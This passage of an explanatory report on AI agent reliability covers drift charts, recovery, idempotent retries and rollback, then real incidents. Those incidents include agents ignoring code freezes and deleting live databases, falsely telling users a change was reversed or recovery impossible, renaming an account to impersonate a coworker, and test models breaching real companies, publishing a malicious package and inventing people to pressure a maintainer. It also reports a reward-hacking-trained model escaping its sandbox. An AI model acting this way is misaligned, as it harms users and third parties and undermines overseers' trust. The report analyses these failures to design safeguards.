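D also needs a baseline, because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 200 reference tasks, two runs of the set with nothing changed will differ on about 36 tasks (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 200). About 18 of these will look like new failures. The shop should therefore run the old version twice, and suspect drift only if the new version's results differ from the old version's on clearly more tasks than the two old runs differ from each other.

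In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test the next. The paper suggests that a silent change in the supplier's infrastructure was the cause, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

Reference tasks can't reveal changes in the customers, so the shop also needs to watch live cases. It can use a control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its normal range. Suppose a program checks 200 refund cases a day and normally finds a problem in 4% of them, or eight cases. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8 cases. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here is 17 or more problem cases.

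If nothing changes, this chart will give a false alarm about once a year. If the problem rate rises to 6%, the chart has only a 9% chance of signalling the rise on any given day, so detection takes about 11 days on average.

A cumulative sum chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, explains that the chart adds up small deviations until they cross a threshold. The shop could add each day's problem cases above ten to a running total, subtract any shortfall and never let the total go below zero. Four days with 12, 13, 11 and 12 problem cases would bring the total to 2, 5, 6 and then 8. A cumulative chart with a threshold of 8 would raise an alarm on the fourth day, while the ordinary chart would not raise one on any of the four days.

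More charts mean more false alarms. If the shop runs 20 independent charts like the first one, it will get a false alarm about every 17 days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that several detectors raised alarms on multiple days when the data hadn't changed. Stricter thresholds suppressed the false alarms but made some detectors less sensitive to real drift. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, recommends deciding in advance how many false alarms are acceptable, then setting the threshold with data from a period when the system was working normally. An alarm doesn't identify the cause. If live problems rise but the reference tasks give the same results as before, the customers or their orders may have changed, not the agent.

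### When people loosen the checks

Frequent false alarms also give staff a reason to ignore the charts. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how organisations move towards accidents through ordinary decisions of this kind. In his model, daily work has three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload becomes unacceptable or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

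People may not notice this movement, because a system with several layers of protection can lose one without any visible effect. One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People running different parts of the operation had made decisions that seemed sensible locally, but none of them could see the combined effect.

At the refund desk, staff might at first read every claim above $200. After three months without a bad one, they start approving claims in batches. A manager raises the agent's own limit to $300 to shorten the queue. An engineer turns off the daily check because its last four alarms were false. Each decision is defensible, but together they remove most of the protection against an agent that has lost its refund limit. The danger is greatest when the agent drifts while people are checking its work less carefully,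 because either change alone can happen without consequences.

Rasmussen's account is qualitative and comes from industrial accidents, so it can't predict how quickly a team will loosen its checks. Some loosening is also justified, because a team learns which checks are useless. Rasmussen recommended making the safety boundary visible to the people working near it, instead of telling them to be more careful. The shop could add a few invalid test claims to the staff queue each month and record how many the staff reject. If the share falls from 95% to 70%, the shop will know that its approval step has weakened before a real invalid claim gets through.

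## Why do agents fail to recover after something goes wrong?

Recovery has five steps: noticing the problem, stopping before it gets worse, establishing what has already happened, repairing the damage and resuming the task. An agent can fail at any of them, and a failure at one step often causes a failure at the next. If the refund agent never finds out that a payment went through, it may try to fix the problem by paying again.

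### Noticing and stopping

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of those runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

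Noticing a problem didn't lead to a repair. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually with a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in a different form.

These figures make recovery look worse than it is, because the sample excludes successful runs, and a run that recovered would usually have succeeded. The labels also came from a language model, and the study didn't measure how often people would agree with them.

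Some agents keep running when they are making no progress. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A limit on turns without progress would have ended the run much sooner.

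A run can also stop without the user finding out. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had written, which hid the crash from the user.

Sometimes a person tells the agent to stop or change course. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on simulated tasks, with 67 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of failure. Failing to respond to an interruption and resisting a correction were among the less common kinds, while misleading context led to unsafe behaviour in 77.9% of runs.

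This is mildly reassuring, but the conversations lasted at most four turns, and individual human labels matched the automated judge's verdict only 78% of the time. When the limit was raised to ten turns in 180 of the scenarios, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%.

A stop order sent as a message works only if the model follows it on its next pass through the cycle. Having the runtime refuse all further tool calls is safer because it works regardless of the model's output. Neither method can recall a payment request that has already been sent.

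### Retry, switch or give up?

An agent that notices a failed tool call can try again, use another tool or abandon the task. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ToolMaze to test this choice. They ran nine models on 400 tasks, each in one version without faults and four with different kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 test cases. The faults were either visible, such as an error message, or hidden in a well-formed but wrong result, and either temporary or permanent.

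The right response to a temporary fault was to retry. For a permanent one, it was to find another route, or to stop if there was none. These are the average recovery rates when the instructions warned the agents that tools might fail:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Hidden | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents are fairly good at repeating a call that returned an error, but much worse at other kinds of recovery. A warning made a large difference for some models. With hidden temporary faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.25% of tasks with a warning and 6.75% without one.

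Recovery improved less with model size than ordinary performance did. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success without faults and 4.9 points in recovery. Six models from different developers are a small sample for such a trend.

Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to futile retries. Their measure of recovery cost can't confirm this, because it assigns every failed run the maximum value, however many calls the agent made. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), provides clearer evidence of a wasteful loop. They removed the usual limits from SagaLLM, a system that plans a whole task in advance, and gave it a scheduling problem with permanently broken machines. SagaLLM replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens (fragments of text) and made about 34,000 unnecessary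 attempts to undo actions before it gave up.

A low limit on retries loses little. Suppose half of all faults are temporary, and each retry has a 50% chance of succeeding if the fault is temporary. After one failed retry, the probability that the fault is permanent is 67%. After three, it is 89%, and the retries would already have overcome 87.5% of the temporary faults.

### When no confirmation comes back

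Retrying a payment can cost money, whereas retrying a read only takes time. Suppose the refund agent requests $60 for the broken kettle and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the shop has paid.

If the refund took effect in 60% of such cases, then out of 100 of them:

| Agent's response | In the 60 cases where the shop paid | In the 40 cases where it didn't |
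|---|---|---|
| Retry | The customer receives $120 | The customer receives $60 |
| Assume success | The customer has $60 | The customer receives nothing |
| Reverse the refund | The shop takes back money it owed | The shop charges the customer for a refund that never arrived |
| Ask the payment service | The agent records the refund | The agent sends the refund |

If 60% of the refunds took effect, always retrying duplicates those refunds, and always assuming success leaves the other 40% unissued. Knowing the percentage doesn't help the agent much, because the better rule, assuming success, is still wrong 40% of the time.

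Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, treat the first three responses as separate anomalies with the same cause: the runtime acts while the outcome is unknown. They count a blind reversal as a violation even when it turns out well. They also explain why the problem is harder for agents than for databases. When the parties to a database transaction lose contact, they follow a shared recovery procedure that eventually settles the outcome. An agent and an outside payment service share no such procedure, so the outcome stays unknown unless the service offers a way to check it.

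Even a lookup can mislead the agent if it happens too early. The original request may still be in a queue, so a search that finds no refund can be out of date minutes later. The agent needs a way to retry that is safe whether or not the original request goes through.

### Making a retry safe

The usual solution is idempotency, the property that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Before the first attempt, the runtime assigns the refund a fixed ID, such as "1182-kettle-1", and sends it with the request. The payment service stores every ID it has processed. If the same ID arrives again, the service returns the original result without issuing another refund. In the 100 cases above, retrying would then pay the 40 customers who had received nothing, without paying the other 60 twice.

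Agents complicate retries because the model writes the request anew each time. Wang and colleagues point out that a retry may differ from the original in content or form, so an identifier calculated from the original text may not match it. If the agent gives the reason for a refund as "broken kettle" the first time and "damaged kettle" the second, the service could treat the requests as two refunds. The runtime should therefore create the identifier and keep it across retries. It also needs a rule for what counts as a new action, since a customer might legitimately receive $40 for the kettle today and the remaining $20 tomorrow.

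An action ledger is the runtime's own record of its actions. Before sending a refund request, the runtime records the refund and its identifier and marks the entry as in progress. It marks the entry as finished once the confirmation arrives. If the runtime crashes in between, it finds the unfinished entry when it restarts and tries to resolve it by checking the target system, a step called reconciliation. In this case, it queries the payment service about "1182-kettle-1" and records the refund as finished if the service has paid it. If the service has definitely not paid, the runtime can send the request again. If the payment status is unclear, the entry stays open.

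### Testing the safeguards separately

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured what these safeguards contribute. The study injected ten classes of fault into one runtime, including crashes before and after an action, duplicate requests, lost responses and failures to save records. The runtime added alerts, updated tickets or changed the status of cases in a test system, which kept its own record of every change. The study ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the counts matched in all the planned comparisons.

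| Set-up | Repeated the change | Made the change but never recorded it as finished | Left the outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three simpler runtimes | 117 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| All safeguards | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| All except reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| All except the ledger functions | 0 of 300 | 170 of 170 | 0 of 100 |

(The totals differ because each measure applies to different faults.)

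The study takes its title from the third row, which shows the results without reconciliation. The runtime never repeated a change, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 known cases where it had crashed just after making one. In the refund desk example, the customer would have been paid exactly once, but the shop would be unable to confirm the payment to them.

In a follow-up where responses were lost or delayed, the simpler runtimes repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials, all of which involved adding an alert or updating a ticket. In the other 34, the action changed a case's status only if the case still had the expected earlier status, and this check blocked the second attempt. A payment service could prevent duplicate refunds in a similar way by allowing an item to go from "paid" to "refunded" only once.

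The safeguards made the runtime much slower. With all of them, it handled 3.0 operations per second on Windows, compared with 20.6 for the simplest version. The ratio on Linux was similar. Three refunds per second is about 259,000 a day, so the slowdown would hardly affect the shop, but it would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of small changes. The full runtime did not mark an action as finished until it had saved the evidence. When Xu made saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

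The study tested one runtime against a purpose-built test system, and all the trials reused 96 model responses collected beforehand from 24 cases, so the matching results on Windows and Linux aren't an independent replication. Retries always had the same wording as the original request because the responses were fixed. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a reworded request would defeat the identity check.

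Many existing tools give a runtime little information. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. The standard labels describe a tool only roughly, and none can fully express the information a runtime needs, such as how to look up an earlier request.

### Undoing an action

Once the runtime has determined what happened, it may have to reverse part of it. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into smaller ones, each with a compensating action that undoes it. If a travel agent program books a flight and a hotel but can't reserve a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

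Some actions can't be fully undone. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. An email is harder to undo because the recipient can't unread it. If the refund agent wrongly confirms a payment, it can send a correction, but the customer may already have spent the money.

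Compensation can fail too. Perera and colleagues built a recovery layer that logs every tool call, retries failures, looks for alternatives and finally undoes earlier actions in reverse order. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. An ordinary agent did this in none of three attempts, even when its instructions explained how to recover. With the recovery layer, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in two of three attempts, and the stronger GPT-5.4 in none of three. Three attempts are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that the layer isn't dependable.

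If the layer can't find a compensating action for a tool, it also treats the tool as having no lasting effects. This is wrong for an email tool, because a sent email has a lasting effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that every instruction allowing a lasting effect must also state how to compensate for it. It adds that current runtimes fall furthest short of its design on this point.

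When an action can't be undone, the alternative is to delay it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent make reversible bookings immediately but holds its emails until the rest of the task has succeeded. In 500 trials where a problem meant the email should not go out, a runtime without protection sent all 500, one that relied on compensation sent 400, and one that restored a saved state and retried sent 200. Atomix sent none, and still delivered all 500 valid emails in a matching set of trials. Two other methods that held emails back did equally well but needed more custom code.

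Holding actions back depends on somebody labelling the tools correctly. When the email tool had the wrong label, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails. This method also can't guarantee that several irreversible actions either all happen or none do, since the first may take effect before the second fails.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole task. The agent edits a temporary copy of its files, and its messages wait in an outbox while the runtime checks everything together. This can catch an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and posts the summary to a team channel, even though each step looks harmless on its own. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its test before they took effect, compared with 14 for methods adapted from existing defences. Discarding the changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in a test of only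 five prepared sequences.

Delay doesn't suit every task. An agent that negotiates a price has to send an offer to get a reply, and the refund agent can't hold back every message while a customer waits in a chat.

### Going back to an earlier point

When the damage is confined to files, the runtime can restore them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working files together at every step. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point, and the runtime restores the context and files from that point and adds a note about what the agent has already tried. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%.

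In a more direct test of recovery, the researchers took 50 stuck runs and told the agent to try a different approach. It recovered in 8% of them when it continued from where it was, and in 30% when it could rewind.

One task shows why rewinding to an earlier point can work better than starting again. The agent had to repair a software library and catalogue some image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. A wrong setting overwrote those six. An agent that carried on couldn't recreate them exactly. Another that started from scratch lost its correct repairs each time and still hadn't finished after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the point just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and completed the task.

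Partially rewinding an agent can be worse than not rewinding it at all. When the runtime restored the agent's context but left its file changes in place, the success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% without any rewinding. Presumably the agent was working from a history that no longer matched its files.

The same mismatch would be dangerous at the refund desk, because AgentRewind can't reverse a request to an outside service. If the runtime rewinds to a point before the kettle refund, the agent's context no longer shows the payment, even though the money has been sent. The agent might then pay again, unless the note about the earlier attempt mentions the payment. The runtime therefore must not rewind the ledger. Saved states must also be inaccessible to the agent, since an agent that can delete both the data and its backups may leave nothing to restore.

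Restoring a saved state can also restore the cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. These judgments come from reading the records, and nobody has rerun the tasks to check them.

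Work on rollback is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for reversing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, were even rarer.

### When should a person take over?

A person should take over when the agent can't establish what happened and has no safe way to retry. For the lost refund, a blind retry has an expected loss of $36 (60% of $60), while a staff check costs about $2. The agent should also hand over a case if a compensating action fails, if the same step has failed three times, or if the evidence conflicts and the next action is irreversible. The runtime can apply most of these rules, which is safer than relying on the agent to report that it is stuck.

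Staff then need to know what has already happened. A handover record for the kettle might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Refund $60 for a broken kettle, order 1182 |
| Actions with lasting effects | 14:02: refund request sent, identity "1182-kettle-1" |
| Status | Unknown; no reply by 14:03 |
| Checks so far | 14:05: payment lookup unavailable |
| What the customer knows | The shop is checking the payment |
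| Safe next step | Look up the refund, or retry with the same identity |
| Unsafe next step | Issue a new refund |
| Agent's access | Runtime has blocked payments on this order |

The runtime should take the actions and their status from the ledger, not from the agent's own summary. The summary may leave out a rule or repeat the false belief that caused the problem, and a reader couldn't tell. The entry about the customer matters because a false email can remain uncorrected even when the payment is correct.

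The handover also has to work from staff back to the agent. If someone on staff completes the refund by hand, they need to enter it in the ledger under the same identity before unblocking the agent. Otherwise the agent will find an unfinished refund there and may pay it again.

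## What do real incidents show about how these failures combine?

Experiments usually introduce one fault at a time, but real incidents tend to involve several. In September 2025, a developer asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start. It then falsely told the developer that it had reversed the change. It also added a software library without checking that it would run on that service, which caused a crash and an emergency rollback.

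Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, analysed 547 failures of coding agents, including this one. They started with 16,586 issues, which are public reports that users had posted on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and people then read the candidates and confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rated 326 of them as high or critical in severity. These were the five most common types:

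| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| It destroyed data, code or files | 134 | 24.5% |
| It got around an access restriction | 100 | 18.3% |
| It lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 | 16.3% |
| It claimed to have done something it hadn't done | 86 | 15.7% |

One incident can have several labels, so the shares overlap. The paper's total of 189 incidents in which an agent misrepresented its work adds the counts for three labels, so the number of separate incidents may be lower.

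### Why the reports give no failure rate

The 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues collected. We can't calculate the share of agent runs that fail, because nobody knows how many runs produced these reports.

The count of failures is also incomplete, because users report only what they notice and care about. In one case, an agent set up an oversized cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. Severe incidents make up 60% of reports but likely a smaller share of all failures, because minor failures probably go unreported more often.

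The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. Bug fixing and system configuration account for over 65% of the incidents. If they make up the same share of what developers ask agents to do, they are no riskier than other tasks. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the risk of each task, but they write that letting an agent change a codebase makes a serious failure more likely. This is plausible, since an agent that can only read files can't delete them, but the reports don't measure it.

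Most reports also lack a record of the agent's steps. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed nine of 15 sampled incidents to the model and six to the software around it, a result they call preliminary. A few incidents are documented in enough detail to reconstruct what the agent believed, what it could do, what should have stopped it and what could be restored. "Belief" here means an assumption visible in the agent's messages, recorded reasoning or actions.

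### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, its founder Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building an app on Replit when the service's agent deleted the live database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Before the deletion, the agent's database queries had returned nothing. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. This is weak evidence, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without a reliable record of the cause. The empty results are a better clue, since agents in the *AgentCheck* tests often handled such results badly, but none of the accounts establishes whether the agent assumed that the data was missing or that the query had failed.

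The agent could delete live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't known. The freedom he gave the agent to experiment therefore included the ability to destroy real people's records.

The agent deleted the database during a code freeze. Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation and did not change the agent's access to the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried to impose another freeze two days later, and the agent broke that one too.

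The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that rollbacks cover database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to the relevant documentation. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

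The harm depended on the combination of failures. The agent could have deleted only test data if the development database had been separate, and Lemkin could have restored the records straight away if he had received a correct answer about rollback. Replit says it has since separated the two databases and that its agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly describes Anthropic as Cursor's operator. The AI Incident Database's *Anysphere* records that a separate company, Anysphere, developed Cursor.

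The most detailed accounts come from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, and from Railway, which hosted the database. Both had an interest in how readers divided the blame, so the points they agree on are the most reliable.

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in staging, a test version of the service, when it found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the task it was doing, but it has the same weakness as the Replit agent's.

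The agent needed access to Railway to delete the volume. It found a token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage the company's web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his account. He didn't know it could delete data.

The two accounts disagree about whether he could have avoided this. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token's access. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that users could limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment. He admits, though, that the token creation process didn't make this choice clear.

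Even the narrower token might not have helped. A token restricted to staging couldn't have touched the live database, but a token for managing a live service's addresses presumably has to work in the live environment. If so, PocketOS needed a token that could change an address but not delete a volume. Abdelwahab's description of project tokens mentions limits on where they work, but none on which operations they allow.

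Two safeguards should have stopped the deletion. The agent violated its instructions, which prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but the agent used Railway's API, which carried them out immediately.

Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion at first appeared to have removed them too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest.

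But Railway also kept off-site disaster backups and later recovered the database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed this. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so anyone who relies on it alone will conclude that three months of bookings were lost for good.

### When one credential defeats two safeguards

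A fault tree shows how failures combine. The analyst starts with a bad outcome and works backwards to its causes, joining them with "and" if all of them must happen and with "or" if any one is enough. For PocketOS, the outcome is permanent data loss, which requires a wrong deletion *and* a failed backup.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent wrongly deletes the live database during some period, and a 5% chance that the backup is unusable. If the two events are independent, the chance of permanent loss is 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or one in 2,000. But if every wrong deletion also removes the backup, because the agent's credential covers both, the chance of permanent loss is 1%. That is 20 times as high, although neither the agent nor the backup has become less reliable.

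The general formula is:

P(deletion and backup failure) = P(deletion) × P(backup failure, given deletion)

The second factor is 5% if the events are independent and 100% if one credential always removes both copies. Engineers call the shared credential a common cause. Even a partial overlap matters:

| Wrong deletions that also remove the backup | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|
| None | 1% × 5% = 0.05% |
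| One in ten | 1% × (10% + 90% × 5%) = 0.145% |
| Half | 1% × (50% + 50% × 5%) = 0.525% |
| All | 1% × 100% = 1% |

More backups help only if the common cause can't reach them. If the first backup is independent, a second independent one with the same 5% failure rate would reduce the chance of losing every copy from 0.05% to 0.0025%. If the credential that deletes the data also deletes the first backup, the chance is 1%. A second backup that the same credential deletes would leave it at 1%, while one out of the credential's reach, as Railway's off-site copies were, would reduce it to 0.05%.

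In a model of the Replit incident, the deleted data stays lost if either the backup fails or nobody tries to use it. If the backup fails 5% of the time, and there is a 30% chance that the owner believes a false message that recovery is impossible, the chance that at least one of these prevents recovery is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 33.5%. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of a wrong deletion gives a 0.335% chance of lasting data loss, nearly seven times the figure for an owner who always tries the backup.

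These percentages are invented, since no company has published real ones for its agents. A fault tree is still useful without them, because it shows which safeguards need to be independent. At the refund desk, if the payment limit and the staff review both rely on the agent's summary of the order, one mistake in the summary can defeat both. The analyst should therefore check, for every pair of safeguards, whether a single credential, record or model could disable both.

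Fault trees are also limited to the events that somebody has listed. If Crane had drawn one on the day of the deletion, it would have omitted the off-site copies and overestimated the risk. More often, the missing event is another cause of failure, so the tree underestimates the risk.

### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched records from 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems.

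The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the internet connection open. The agents therefore started with a false belief that came from their operator.

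Three models were involved, and they responded differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had a fictional target with the same name as a real company, and it attacked the real one in four runs. Its reasoning eventually recognised in all four that the system was real. In two, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
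- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software registry. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year 2026 seemed to be invented.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise, and stopped.

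The first two cases resemble the runs in *SSCBench* where an agent had counterevidence before it acted but still relied on the false information. More checking wouldn't have been enough, because these agents had already found the evidence and explained it away.

The third model was the newest, which is consistent with newer models behaving better. Anthropic warns against relying on this pattern because the incidents weren't a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence.

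The agents' authority is harder to define here than in the database cases. Their task was to break into a computer, so they were authorised to attack, but not to attack the target they chose. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to measure what the models could do.

Checking the network beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or cut them short. But the testers' mistaken belief that the environment was sealed was a common cause of failure. It gave them little reason to watch for traffic to real companies, and it led to a false statement in the instructions, which gave the models a reason to treat those companies as part of the test. Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), acknowledges that the company had relied largely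 on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Little of the damage was reversible. The registry removed the malicious package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In the most serious incident, the agent obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The company can replace the credentials but can't undo the exposure of the data. The earliest incidents took place in April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

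### Whose failure was it?

Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The follow-up a month later gave more weight to the models' role and named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to preserve its earlier belief, and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic suspects that flawed training contributed. If a model can earn rewards by cheating during training, it may learn to pursue success by any available means. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model without this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

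The comparison shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the April and July incidents, because the models involved were trained differently. Anthropic is also assessing its own products, and it planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

Both explanations can be true. Either a closed connection or a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have been enough on its own to protect the three organisations.

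### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

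| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What the agents were told | They had no internet access | Nothing that specifically ruled out such use of the internet |
| Filters against cyberattacks | Off | Off |
| Affected runs | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |
| How the testers found out | They searched old records | A security alert showed unusual data transfers |
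| Time from first action to discovery | About three months | Three days |

A false statement about internet access can't explain AISI's incident, because AISI deliberately opened the connection. Correcting the false statement in Anthropic's instructions might therefore not have been enough. However, AISI doesn't know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so a mistaken belief may still have played a part.

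The difficulty of the task may also have contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. Several of Anthropic's runs went wrong after the agent failed to reach its fictional target. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed.

The two rates, 0.004% and 8.2%, can't be compared directly because Anthropic's total covers many different tests, while AISI's runs all came from one evaluation with the internet open. Comparing models within AISI's evaluation is a little more informative. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) accounted for 17 of the actions, and one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) accounted for the other two.

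Even these percentages are unreliable, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left material for others to find.

### How errors spread between agents

That agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files with instructions for using them. Later agents found and used some of these, so one agent's failure changed the conditions in which others worked.

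AISI observed this behaviour but didn't test its cause, and the later agents might have gone out of bounds even without the leftover material. Repeating the challenge with and without that material could test this. Menon and colleagues made a similar comparison in their stock-trading tests, where the history of a model that had drifted was enough to make two newer models drift too.

Errors can also spread to systems the agent has no information about. One of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package belonged to a security company, whose scanner automatically installs new packages to check them. The package sent the agent credentials for the company's systems, and the agent used them to get further in, although it had never chosen the company as a target. A fault tree covering only the test environment would not have included that company.

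When agents work in sequence, an error reaches the final output only if it survives every handover. Yang and colleagues found a 94.7% rate for false claims in a second agent's report. At that rate, an error would survive three handovers 85% of the time (0.947 cubed). Checks that each catch half the errors at a handover would reduce this to about 11%, if the checks are independent.

Shared memory is more dangerous because many agents can read the same note. Suppose a refund agent wrongly saves the note "Managers have approved refunds up to $450". Three later agents read each such note, and each has a 40% chance of repeating the claim in a new note. Every wrong note leads to an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 more, so the number of new wrong notes tends to grow by 20% each round. If the runtime marks the claim as unverified and this lowers the chance to 30%, the average falls to 0.9. The error then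 stops spreading after an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 notes, including the first.

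## How do the findings change the design?

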